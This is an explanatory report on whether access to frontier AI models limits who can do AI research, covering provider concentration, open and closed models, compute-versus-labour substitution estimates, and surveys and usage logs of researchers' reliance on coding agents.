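# Access to frontier AI models as a constraint on AI research, and the effects of dependence on a few providers

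## Commercial models in AI research

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. In 2026 most frontier models are large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text. They write prose and computer code, and can carry out long tasks when connected to other software. The companies that build them sell access through apps and through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's software send requests to a model running on the company's machines. A company that sells access to models in this way is a provider.

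AI researchers use commercial models to search the literature, write and debug code, run experiments and interpret the results, so work on the next generation of AI depends in part on buying access to the current one. The providers also employ researchers who work on the same problems. An AI researcher who buys a coding tool from one of these companies is therefore often competing with it, at least loosely, whereas a chemist who buys a spectrometer is not usually competing with its maker.

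### From idea to result

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development into four activities: coming up with ideas and choosing among them, designing experiments (which includes writing the code and gathering the data), running the experiments, and analysing the results. Companies that build frontier models do all this at a much larger scale. They train each model on thousands of specialised chips working together, then evaluate it by testing what it can do and where it fails. Training a leading model takes more than 100 days, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly compendium of AI statistics.

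Most projects are far smaller. Suppose a doctoral student suspects that a small language model will learn arithmetic from fewer examples if the easy sums come first. The student asks an AI research assistant that can search the web and read papers whether anyone has tried this. Many people have tried something similar, and the assistant summarizes their work and lists a few variants that seem untested, though the student still has to check. A model can also help choose among the variants. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks (standard tests), in some cases more accurately than human experts.

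The student then turns to a coding agent, a model running in a loop with access to the project's files. It reads them, writes changes, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best known. The student describes the experiment in a paragraph, and the agent writes a script that generates the sums and sorts them by difficulty, a second script that trains the model, and a control version that presents the same sums in random order. It can then launch a few dozen training runs on a university machine, restart the ones that crash, test each trained model on sums it has not seen, and plot the scores. The student still has to decide whether the difference between the two groups is larger than chance would produce and whether the comparison was fair, though an assistant can help with that too.

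The agent is much less useful once the project needs large experiments. A reviewer will want to know whether the effect holds in a large model, and coding help doesn't supply the computing capacity to test that. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of training a new version of a frontier model in the billions of dollars. Engineers also have to watch large runs for signs of trouble and intervene using rules of thumb that are hard to write down. As of March 2026, Chan and colleagues had found little data on how well AI systems help with this supervision.

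Software can already carry out a student-sized research project from start to finish. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that generates an idea, runs the experiments and writes the manuscript without a human intervening between stages. A controlling program prompts a language model for candidate code, runs it, monitors the logs and moves on when preset criteria are met. In the version that starts from a human-written code template, the settings allow at most five experiments, four retries after an error, and two hours per experiment. This is far smaller than a frontier training run, but it would cover much of what a student does in a first year.

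The share of a researcher's time that such tools could take over is harder to estimate. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) reports a survey of 31 doctoral students in computer systems, a neighbouring field. They spent 21.5% of their effort on designing algorithms and 20.1% on evaluating them, the two stages that the paper shows AI automating. The rest went to tasks such as communicating results and building a framework for testing solutions. The sample is tiny and agents have improved since, so the split is only a rough guide.

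### Who sells the strongest models

As of December 2026, three American companies sell the strongest models: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). Estimates of their market share vary a lot by source. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report on business spending published on 3 November, puts their share of business spending on models through APIs at 95%. Menlo is a venture capital firm that invests in Anthropic, which it ranks first. The report draws on a survey of nearly 400 decision-makers at US companies, which the polling firm Morning Consult ran from 8 to 26 September, according to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), an article in a Chinese business newspaper.

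Two other estimates differ considerably. Counterpoint Research's *Global LLM Adoption and Revenue Snapshot* covers worldwide revenue and includes Microsoft and the Chinese developers, which lowers the three companies' combined share to 72.5%. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, by a16z, another venture capital firm, puts OpenAI well ahead.

| Source | What it measures | Period | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
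|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | Business spending on models through APIs | 2026 | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| Menlo Ventures | The same | 2025 | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Counterpoint Research | Worldwide revenue from language models | First quarter of 2026 | 31.4% | 29.0% | 12.1% |
| a16z | Large companies' spending on models | About the end of 2025 | not given | about 56% | not given |

For roughly the same period, one investor estimated OpenAI's share at 27% and another at 56%. Some of that gap probably comes from what each firm counted and whom it asked. The ranking of the three companies is uncertain and changes quickly. Google lost more than half its share in a year, according to Menlo's figures. It seems much more certain that a few companies take most of the money.

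None of these estimates covers AI researchers separately. Spending on coding tools is probably the closest proxy, since researchers rely on models most visibly for writing code. Menlo estimates this spending at $34 billion a year, of which $24 billion goes to the model developers' own coding agents. This market is also concentrated, with two companies taking 70% of the total, according to Rojas (2026), *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*.

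The companies that sell frontier models also do frontier research, because they need it to produce each new model. Of the 95 notable models from 2025 listed by Stanford HAI, OpenAI produced 19, more than any other organisation, and Google was second with 12. Several of these companies also want AI to do the research. Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as expecting an automated AI researcher by 2028. A tool sold to outside researchers is therefore similar to the one the company is building for its own staff. The contracts reflect this rivalry, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all barring customers from using their services to develop competing models, as Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) documents.

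### Closed, open-weight and unreleased models

A researcher's access to a model depends on whether and how the developer has released it. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) on its own machines and sells access to customers, who send text and get text back. The provider can change the price, block certain requests or withdraw the model. This was the most common arrangement in 2025, and Stanford HAI counts 45 of the 95 notable models as available through an API.

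An open-weight model is one whose parameters anybody can download and, with enough hardware, run and modify. Nobody can withdraw a copy that a university already holds. *Beyond the Binary*, a policy paper from February 2026, credits such models with broadening access and enabling research, and describes them as rapidly closing the performance gap with closed models. However, developers released 80 of those 95 models without the training code, so an outsider can run many open-weight models without being able to reproduce them.

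Open-weight models account for much more use than revenue. Menlo estimates that they handle 19% of US businesses' model use but receive 4% of the spending. The gap also appears on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers reach hundreds of models through a single API. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that in the week of 23 November, open-weight models processed 78% of all tokens, the word fragments by which providers measure and bill text, while closed models received nearly three-quarters of the money. OpenRouter's users are presumably readier than most to switch models for a lower price, so these figures are a poor guide to a typical company, but they show that which models dominate can depend on whether one counts tokens or dollars. The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese. By 岳's account of the Menlo report, Chinese models receive 89% of what US companies spend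 on open models, with Moonshot AI's Kimi alone at 61%.

Unreleased models are available only to the developer's staff and sometimes to selected partners. A laboratory normally uses a model internally before selling it, and may never sell it. *Model access for third parties*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, observed that in late June 2026 the most powerful internal models were not available to the public at any price.

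### Using a model and studying one

For researchers, "access" to a model can mean using it as a tool to get other work done faster, or studying the model itself to find out how it behaves, how it works inside or whether it is dangerous. People on both sides of the debate switch between these meanings without saying so.

One participant in the LessWrong discussion was using Fable, a closed Anthropic model, as a tool to help investigate the inner workings of Pythia, a family of small open models. The versions studied had 70 million and 160 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A model's usefulness as a tool depends on how capable it is, what it costs and how often it refuses a request. To study a model's inner workings, however, a researcher needs to see and alter its internals, which a normal subscription to a closed model does not allow.

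Another participant in the discussion says that people who want to study closed models would benefit from interfaces for fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new data), interfaces that expose a model's internal activity, and the ability to write the opening of its answer. Evaluators often also want a version without the usual safeguards. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, has stated that OpenAI gave it such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol to evaluate before release. This does not establish whether METR's staff could also use the model to speed up their own programming. Most of the dispute about who can do frontier research concerns access to models as research tools rather than as objects of study, though the two overlap when a researcher wants to study a frontier model.

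### The earlier move from universities to industry

The shift of frontier AI research from universities to industry was nearly complete by the time coding agents appeared. Until the early 2000s, academia and industry did roughly equal shares of AI research, according to Eastwood's *Study*, an article on work by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. The three researchers measured industry's subsequent rise in a 2023 paper in *Science*.

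Industry hired 21% of new AI PhDs in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020. Its share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. In image recognition, industry's models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones in 2021, with model size used as a proxy for compute. In Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI*, Ahmed and Thompson examined 20 benchmarks and found that industry, alone or with universities, had the leading model 26% of the time in 2013 and 90% in 2022.

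Publishing changed much less than model building. Papers with an industry co-author rose from 22% of those at leading conferences in 2000 to 38% in 2020, so most still had none. Academics continued to do AI research in large numbers, but they mostly stopped building the largest and best-performing models. By 2025 they had stopped almost entirely, and Stanford HAI attributes 87 of that year's 95 notable models to industry and one to academia.

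Ahmed and Thompson attribute the shift to companies having more data, skilled people and compute. Companies had more of all three because they had more money. US federal agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, about what Google spent on DeepMind alone in 2019. In Canada, academic demand for the chips used in machine learning grew 25-fold from 2013, and in recent years the national computing platform could meet only 20% of it. In other sciences, universities cope with companies' greater wealth by dividing the work with them. In pharmaceuticals, Thompson told Eastwood, universities can identify drug targets at a reasonable cost while companies pay for the clinical trials. AI research can't be divided as cleanly because basic and applied work overlap. Google researchers developed the Transformer, the design underlying today's language models, as basic research in 2017,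 and companies began using it in their models almost at once.

The list of inputs to AI research includes data, people and compute, but not AI models used as research tools, which there was little reason to include in 2023. If a coding agent now does a large part of a researcher's work, access to the best agent may belong on the list, and a few companies would control that input as well. But a subscription costs far less than a computing cluster, so these tools might instead help universities and small groups recover some of what they lost.

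Access to the strongest models may limit who can do frontier AI research, or these tools may spread the ability to do it widely. The two views differ on how much the best model adds over the next best, and on who will be allowed to use it.

One view is that access to frontier models increasingly limits who can do AI research. Konwinski, a researcher and company founder, warns of a "permissioned frontier", where a handful of private companies decide who can take part and which lines of research they may follow.

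One view is that capable AI will soon be abundant, and the advantage will go to whoever uses it best. In *Cut Off*, Leicht writes that this view is most popular far from San Francisco, among countries planning to get by with models that are good enough. Leicht instead expects cost and security to limit access.

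## What it means for access to be a constraint

A binding constraint is the input whose shortage limits output, so adding more of it raises output, while adding more of the other inputs does little. If a biology laboratory has one microscope and ten biologists, an eleventh biologist adds very little. To test whether model access is a binding constraint, one could give a research group the best model in existence, change nothing else, and measure how much more research the group produced. If output hardly rose, something else would be limiting the group's research, even if its members wanted the model.

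### Model access and the other inputs

The companies with the best models usually also have the most chips, data, money and skilled people, so it is easy to blame one shortage for the effects of another. *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* (Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane, 2022) treats model access as a separate resource, and proposes that a planned US national resource for AI research provide it alongside compute and data. One of its examples is a study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3, an OpenAI model that cost an estimated $4.6 million to train. The paper estimates that the study needed less than $100 of compute, since OpenAI had already paid to train the model.

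Compute is the hardest input to separate from access, because running a model takes compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes experimental compute, which runs the experiments, from inference compute, which runs the AI systems that help with the research. A researcher who hits the usage limit on a coding agent is short of inference compute, even if the provider would sell more. This happens even at the chip company Nvidia. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning research there, told Fortune (2026) that the team's main complaint was that it wanted higher limits and more GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work).

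A student who can't afford a model that is on sale is short of money, and a grant would fix the problem. Access in the strict sense is the constraint when the developer has not released the model or will not let this customer use it for this task, so no grant would help. Data can be out of reach in the same way. Brookings cites WhatsApp, whose users sent roughly 100 billion messages a day in 2020, as an example of a resource that universities can't match.

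Talent overlaps with model access because a coding agent does some of what a skilled engineer would do. It seems most natural to count the work of both as research labour, and to treat a better model as making each researcher more productive.

### The argument in four premises

The argument that model access concentrates frontier research in a few companies needs four premises:

1. Strong models speed up AI research substantially.
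2. The strongest models are unequally available.
3. Substitutes, such as open-weight models or extra staff, do not close the gap.
4. The gap feeds itself, because whoever has the best models uses them to build better ones sooner.

If models sped up research only slightly, researchers without the best one would lose little. If everyone could use the strongest models, or something nearly as good, research would speed up a lot but nobody would gain an advantage. Without the feedback, outsiders would work at a steady disadvantage, which is unfair but would not necessarily push them out of the field.

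In Cunningham and colleagues' model of this feedback, AI progress accelerates without extra people or chips if the product of three quantities exceeds one. The first is the return to research effort, which they estimate at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The second is the response of capabilities to better algorithms, which is about 6.5 when measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combination of many benchmark scores. The third is the extra research effort that each additional index point makes possible, which would have to be at least 15% for progress to accelerate.

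Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% per index point, based on reports from Anthropic staff that Claude made them four times as productive over a period when the company's models gained 16 points. The authors think the fourfold figure is too high, but also that the return per point is rising. The argument about concentration doesn't require a return as high as their 15% threshold. A company can pull away from its rivals with a much lower return, as long as the models it keeps to itself help its researchers more than the models it sells help researchers elsewhere.

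How much research outsiders lose depends on how much a group can do with better labour when its compute stays the same. The four premises don't establish this, even if they all hold.

### A worked example

Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. Let $C$ be the compute available for experiments and $L$ the amount of research labour, including AI help, so that $L = 3$ means AI lets the same staff do three times as much work. With equal weights on the two inputs, output is

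$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}C^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. At zero, they must be used in fixed proportions, so extra labour without extra compute is useless. Above 1, a group can make up for most of a shortage of one with plenty of the other.

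Suppose that insiders at a frontier laboratory have $C = 1$ and $L = 3$, while an equally large group of outsiders has $C = 0.1$ and $L = 1.5$. These numbers are illustrative but plausible. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent estimated that AI raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. As for compute, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

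With an elasticity of 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, the formula becomes $\sqrt{CL}$. Insiders produce 1.73 and outsiders 0.39. If the outsiders get the insiders' models, their $L$ rises to 3 and their output to 0.55, a gain of 41%. If they instead get the insiders' compute but keep their weaker models, their output more than triples, to 1.22.

With an elasticity of 0.5, output is the harmonic mean, $2CL/(C+L)$. The outsiders' output starts at 0.188. Equal models raise it to 0.194, a gain of about 3%, while equal compute raises it to 1.2, more than six times as much as they started with. Even an infinitely productive AI researcher could raise it only to 0.2, because the outsiders would have too little compute to run its experiments. Better models also help more when a group already has compute. A group with $C = 1$ would gain 25% from the same switch from $L = 1.5$ to $L = 3$.

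The equal weights are also a choice. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives labour a weight of 0.7, based on its share of research and development spending in general. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives compute a weight of about two-thirds, because that is roughly its share of research spending at a frontier laboratory. Under Cobb-Douglas, equal models would raise the outsiders' output by 62% with the first weighting and by 26% with the second. Labour's weight would have to exceed about 77% before the better models raised their output more than the extra compute would.

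### Estimates of the real elasticity

The best-known attempt to measure the elasticity is *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), for which Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If firms responded by buying a lot more compute per researcher, the two inputs are probably good substitutes. If firms kept the mix about the same, the inputs probably aren't. The elasticity is the percentage rise in compute per researcher for each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute.

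This gave an estimate of 2.58, which would mean that compute and labour can easily replace each other. But a laboratory that trains bigger models also needs bigger experiments to learn about them, so Whitfill and Wu tried a second version that replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a firm could run at close to the scale of its largest models. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. In that version, extra labour adds nothing without extra frontier-scale experiments.

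In terms of the example, the two estimates are at opposite ends of the range:

| Elasticity | Basis | Outsiders' output with equal models | Outsiders' output with equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Whitfill and Wu, frontier-scale experiments | unchanged | 10 times |
| 0.5 | Illustration | 1.03 times | 6.4 times |
| 0.7 | Stand-in from manufacturing | 1.16 times | 4.5 times |
| 1 | Cobb-Douglas | 1.41 times | 3.2 times |
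| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, raw compute | 1.82 times | 1.9 times |

The manufacturing figure is an estimate for capital and labour in American factories. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI using it as a guide because there was no estimate from AI research itself. In every row, the outsiders gain more from compute than from better models, although the difference is very small at 2.58.

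I would not put much weight on either of Whitfill and Wu's estimates, and they don't either.

Their sample has 27 observations. They had no direct data on research compute, so they used a press report about OpenAI in 2024 to assume that it was one-third of training compute at every firm in every year. If that ratio changed much over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, and the one based on frontier-scale experiments could be badly wrong, since the assumption holds the number of such experiments constant. The results also varied with the method. They describe the checks as qualitatively similar, but the higher estimate fell from above 1 to 0.89 with a different measure of compute prices. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

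Researchers at the laboratories mostly expect compute to limit progress. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five of them to imagine a 900-fold increase in AI research labour. A key takeaway was that compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck. The sample is small, and the scenario is far more extreme than switching to a better coding agent.

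Much of the disagreement depends on whether a discovery made on a small model still works on a large one. Josephson calls this a key crux in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* If it does, a clever group can do most of its work with little compute, and labour can substitute for compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a reason to doubt this. Much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of changes that help more at larger scale, and a group without large-scale compute would struggle to find such changes.

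An experiment could settle more than another regression on the same four firms. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper approach, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### How short of compute universities are

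The outsiders in the example have a tenth of the insiders' compute, and most academics have far less. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for a few days at a time. About 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and 66% rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at three out of five or lower. One respondent, at an American liberal arts college, had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four gaming-grade GPUs. The survey spread by word of mouth and social media, so researchers unhappy with their access to compute may have been more likely to respond.

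The same paper has some of the most concrete evidence that know-how can replace compute. It estimates that training Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, on four A100s, a type of data-centre GPU, would take 41 days with default settings but 18 with the best combination of known efficiency methods found in a search. A coding agent can now help with that sort of fiddly engineering, so better models probably do let researchers do more with a small compute budget. But the gain is limited, since the version of Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters would still take 170 days on the same four GPUs with the best settings found.

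Two years later, *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still relies on that survey for the number of GPUs an academic can use, so there may be no good newer count. It also reports that median research spending at US computing departments that grant PhDs rose by about 50% between 2020 and 2025. In the most recent year, though, spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending in the bottom quarter barely changed.

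Public computing helps somewhat. The pilot of the National AI Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, and in September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. On older national systems, researchers at the most research-intensive universities used roughly three-quarters of the computing time from 2014 to 2023. The shortage is worse in poorer countries. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) reports that only 5% of Africa's AI researchers have the computing power they need for complex work, and that the rest rely on limited free tools.

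It is less clear that the shortage holds back the research academics actually do. *Resource Democratization*, a survey of more than 500 AI researchers, found that they worried more about talent and data than about compute. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds in its report on the survey that academic and industry researchers were about equally concerned that a lack of compute would keep them from contributing in future. The survey predates coding agents, which may since have eased the shortage of talent.

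The survey team told AIhub, a website about AI research, that academics without much compute have already moved into subfields and projects that don't need it, so they no longer notice the lack. This explanation is plausible, and it means the survey can't show that compute is unimportant, only that people have adapted. The shift also matters for model access, because a better model should help academics most in the low-compute work they moved into.

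Publication records are similarly hard to interpret. Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, identified 5,889 papers on foundation models (large models that others adapt to many uses) at eight conferences. They found that more GPUs were associated with higher acceptance rates and more citations, but caution that wealthy institutions' better reputations and networks could produce the same pattern. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), which studies papers from leading language-processing conferences, reaches the more sceptical conclusion stated in its title.

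### Three research groups

Whether model access is a binding constraint therefore depends a lot on the project. A theorist who proves results about how neural networks learn needs almost no compute, so nearly all the weight in the production function is on labour. If the insiders' best model is twice as useful for proofs as the one the theorist already has, access to it would about double the theorist's output, while access to the insiders' compute would add almost nothing. Model access is then the binding constraint. The gain would be smaller if checking the proofs takes most of the theorist's time.

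An interpretability group, which studies the inner workings of models, is in a similar position as long as its models are small. Khandelwal and colleagues found that four A100s can train the 160-million-parameter version of Pythia from scratch in three days. Most of the group's effort goes into writing analysis code and interpreting the results, and a better coding agent helps with both. If compute had a weight of only 0.1 in a Cobb-Douglas function, equal models would raise the group's output by 87% and equal compute would raise it by 26%. The comparison changes if the group wants to show that its finding holds in a large model, because that takes much more compute and, if the model is closed, the developer's cooperation.

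Compute is mostly what limits a start-up that wants to train a large model. Epoch AI considered three ways a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute might catch up: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and distillation, which means training on the outputs of a stronger model. It judged that distillation could make the gap several times smaller, but that all three together would probably not close it. MiniMax and Zhipu AI can copy other people's ideas but still need to test them, and they use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs.

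The start-up lacks compute because it lacks money. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Chips are scarce, but with a rich enough investor the start-up could in principle rent a lot of the rest. It still could not buy access to an unreleased model, and the providers' ban on building competitors may stop it from using the released ones.

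## How much researchers rely on commercial models

Access to a model can limit research only if researchers would get less done without it, and the number of people who use a tool is a poor measure of that. A student whose coding agent writes and runs all the experiments relies on it, because the project would slow down a lot without it, while a student who only asks a chatbot to polish an abstract would lose perhaps an hour. Even the first student depends on one provider only if no other company's agent, and no open-weight model, could do the job nearly as well.

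Most of the data is about the use of commercial models. The evidence on reliance comes largely from people estimating their own time savings, and the evidence on dependence is mostly indirect.

### Time saved, by scientists' own estimates

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, report that nearly half of the 637 scientists they surveyed use AI every day. Respondents estimated that it saved them just under seven hours a week on average, and they mostly spent that time on more research. Someone who works 45 hours and saves seven would otherwise need 52 hours for the same work, a speed-up of about 1.16. This is a useful gain, but a scientist who lost access to AI would still get most of that work done in 45 hours.

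The true saving may be smaller. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* quotes Codreanu as saying that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. If respondents forgot to subtract that checking, the saving could be about five hours rather than seven. Hall also points out that the survey recruited respondents through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Google, which sells one of the models, helped produce the study.

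Reliance can also vary widely around an average. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38,375 American adults, found that 9% of workers said AI saved them eight or more hours a week, and that this group accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. If scientists are similar, losing access to AI would seriously disrupt the work of a few and barely affect many others. AI researchers are probably overrepresented among the heavy users, but an average across all sciences can't confirm that.

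In a global survey cited in Issues in Science and Technology (2026), 58% of researchers used AI tools in 2025, up from 37% a year earlier.

### Use by AI researchers

The best evidence on AI researchers in particular comes from a provider's own logs. For Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), the company analysed 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026. A language model read each session and assigned it to a field, a subfield and a task, and the research team kept only those labels. 박 (2026), in *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*, a summary on a Korean forum for machine-learning developers, gives the figures by field:

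| Field | Share of the world's researchers | Share of Claude research sessions | Share of Claude Code research sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and machine learning | 1.2% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Computer science | 4.3% | 11.9% | 32.7% |

AI researchers account for about four times as many ordinary Claude sessions as you would expect from their numbers, and nearly 13 times as many Claude Code sessions. Some of this could be classification error, since the classifier chose the right subfield only 74% of the time in a test on 5,000 synthetic transcripts. But to produce the whole gap in Claude Code use, more than half of all its mistakes would have to assign sessions to AI research, one of 318 subfields.

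A bigger problem is that the logs count sessions instead of people, so a researcher who opens 50 sessions a week counts 50 times as much as one who opens a single session. It is also hard to classify sessions as research, because a start-up's engineer and a doctoral student may be running almost the same script. The sample covers only consumer subscriptions, so it leaves out researchers who reach Claude through an employer's account or an API. The logs show that some AI researchers use coding agents a great deal, but not what share use them at all.

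Among scientists in general, data analysis accounted for 48.1% of Claude Code sessions, compared with an estimated 27.6% of research time. Coming up with ideas accounted for 2.1% of sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), although the 528 scientists Anthropic surveyed ranked it as the most important activity for their results. Some idea generation probably took place in sessions with other labels.

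The use of models for ideas is more visible in OpenAI's data. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a special ChatGPT plan. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages. But when scientists were exploring research directions, they often asked the model to propose what to investigate. When they were developing a specific question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked for criticism or refinement. So researchers use models for some of their thinking as well as their coding, though they might find it easier to go back to doing the thinking themselves.

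### What authors disclose

Conference papers provide another measure of AI use, because many venues now ask authors to disclose it. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found a disclosure in 64% of 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, and in 40% of 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference.

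Almost all of these statements were about polishing text. Only 16.1% of the ICLR disclosures mentioned writing or editing code, which is about one in ten of all submissions. It is very unlikely that nine in ten machine-learning papers written in 2025 had no AI help with their code. Mohapatra and Pruthi disclose in their own paper that they wrote part of its software with help from Claude Code.

Authors probably admit to uses that sound harmless. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) describes a similar imbalance between what researchers disclose and what they report in surveys. About 80% of disclosing authors mentioned proofreading and editing, and only about 3.5% mentioned generating text. Some disclosures are copied text rather than accounts of how the model was used in that paper. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that 95 ICLR submissions contained an identical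 statement that the model took no part in the ideas, methods or experiments.

Detection software doesn't rely on researchers to report their model use honestly, but it makes errors of its own. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites an analysis of about 75,000 peer reviews for the same ICLR conference, which classed over 21% as generated by a language model. Most ICLR reviewers are machine-learning researchers, so this is some of the clearest evidence of how they use models when nobody asks them to report it. But it covers only reviewing, which is an unpaid chore, and researchers who use a model for that may not need one for anything else.

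### Coding agents and reliance

Measuring reliance properly would mean taking the tool away from a random half of its users and seeing how much their work slowed. Giving it to randomly chosen non-users is easier. For its study *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), Anthropic gave two free months of Claude Code to 400 randomly chosen social scientists who had not yet adopted a coding agent. They were more likely than the control group to use AI for cleaning data (34% against 25%), analysis (42% against 35%) and checking whether their results were robust (39% against 28%).

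When the free months ended, 31% of participants paid to keep using the tool. Paying is a better sign of reliance than a survey answer because it costs money. The other 69% could apparently manage without paying, though some may have had access through a university or preferred a rival product. The participants had not adopted an agent by March 2026 and were probably the people with the least use for one, so the share who pay would presumably be higher among AI researchers.

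Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a survey of 1,260 people, found that 20% of the social scientists in the study regularly used coding agents in March 2026. The rate ranged from 39% among economists to 4% among education researchers, and doctoral students used agents more than twice as often as tenured professors. By October, regular use among the social scientists in the study had doubled to 40%. Agents seem to spread fastest among people who work mostly with code and data. AI researchers do that more than economists do, so their rate is probably well above 40% by now, but this is a guess based on neighbouring fields.

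Those who do adopt an agent use it a lot. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Some of that may be time when the agent is working while the researcher does something else, so the average is not a reliable measure of how much human work the tool replaces.

### The share of code that AI writes

By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories, but the share of code it writes can differ greatly from how much engineers rely on it. Suppose an engineer used to spend a quarter of the week writing code, and a model now writes 90% of it. The model saves at most 22.5% of the week, a speed-up of no more than 1.3 times, and the time spent reviewing its output reduces that saving.

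Reliance could also be greater than the share of code suggests, because models let people do things they could not do before. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, conducted 53 long interviews, and found that engineers were succeeding at tasks beyond their normal expertise. Hours saved would understate this kind of reliance, because an expert who loses the model can still do the task slowly, while someone who never learned the skill must first learn it or find a colleague to help.

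Outside the laboratories, researchers can look for traces that agents leave in public code. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found that, as of February 2026, between 22% and 29% of 128,018 projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, contained such traces. These projects come from all kinds of programmers, not just researchers, and the count misses agents that leave no trace.

Even a company with Microsoft's resources has relied on another company's models for research. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's staff, discloses that GitHub Copilot wrote the analysis code behind every number and figure in its two results sections and drafted the first version of the manuscript. Copilot is a Microsoft product, but the models behind it were mostly Anthropic's Claude Opus. The researchers chose the questions and methods themselves.

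### Closed models in published papers

AI researchers also use commercial models inside their experiments. A model can grade other models' answers, supply training data or labels, serve as a baseline for a new method, or be the object of the study. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) counted such models in 74,029 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. They used an open-weight model to extract the names of the models used in each paper, and found that it was 94.6% accurate on 100 papers they checked by hand.

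Of the papers published from 2023 to mid-2026, 47.8% used at least one closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and 53.6% used at least one open-weight model. Both figures were higher at the three main conferences, at 57–63% for closed models and 69–72% for open-weight ones, so at least a quarter of the papers there must have used both.

Closed models seem to have lost their lead since the early days of ChatGPT. *Position* (2025), a paper about language models in healthcare, searched for papers posted before June 2024 that named a specific language model in the title or abstract. Of 6,198 such papers, 48% named only closed models, 37% only open ones and 15% both. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, since a paper can use a model without naming it in the title or abstract.

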